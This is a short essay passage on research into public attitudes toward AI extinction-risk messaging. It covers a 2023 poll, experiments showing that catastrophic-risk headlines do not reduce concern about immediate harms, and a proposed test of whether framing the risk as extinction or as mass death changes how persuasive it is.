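In June 2023, Rethink Priorities polled American adults about the statement warning of extinction, and 59% agreed with it while 26% disagreed. But agreeing in a survey commits people to nothing, and the poll didn't offer a version about mass death. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe without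 making them less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

Neither study compared the messages "everyone could die" and "most people could die". Participants in Schubert and colleagues' experiments commonly judged the first 80% of deaths a greater loss than the remaining 20%, which suggests that the two messages might work about equally well. The milder claim may also be easier to believe, which matters if listeners dismiss extinction as science fiction. An experiment could test this cheaply by randomly assigning people to read the same message with different death tolls, then asking how much tax they would pay to reduce the risk.
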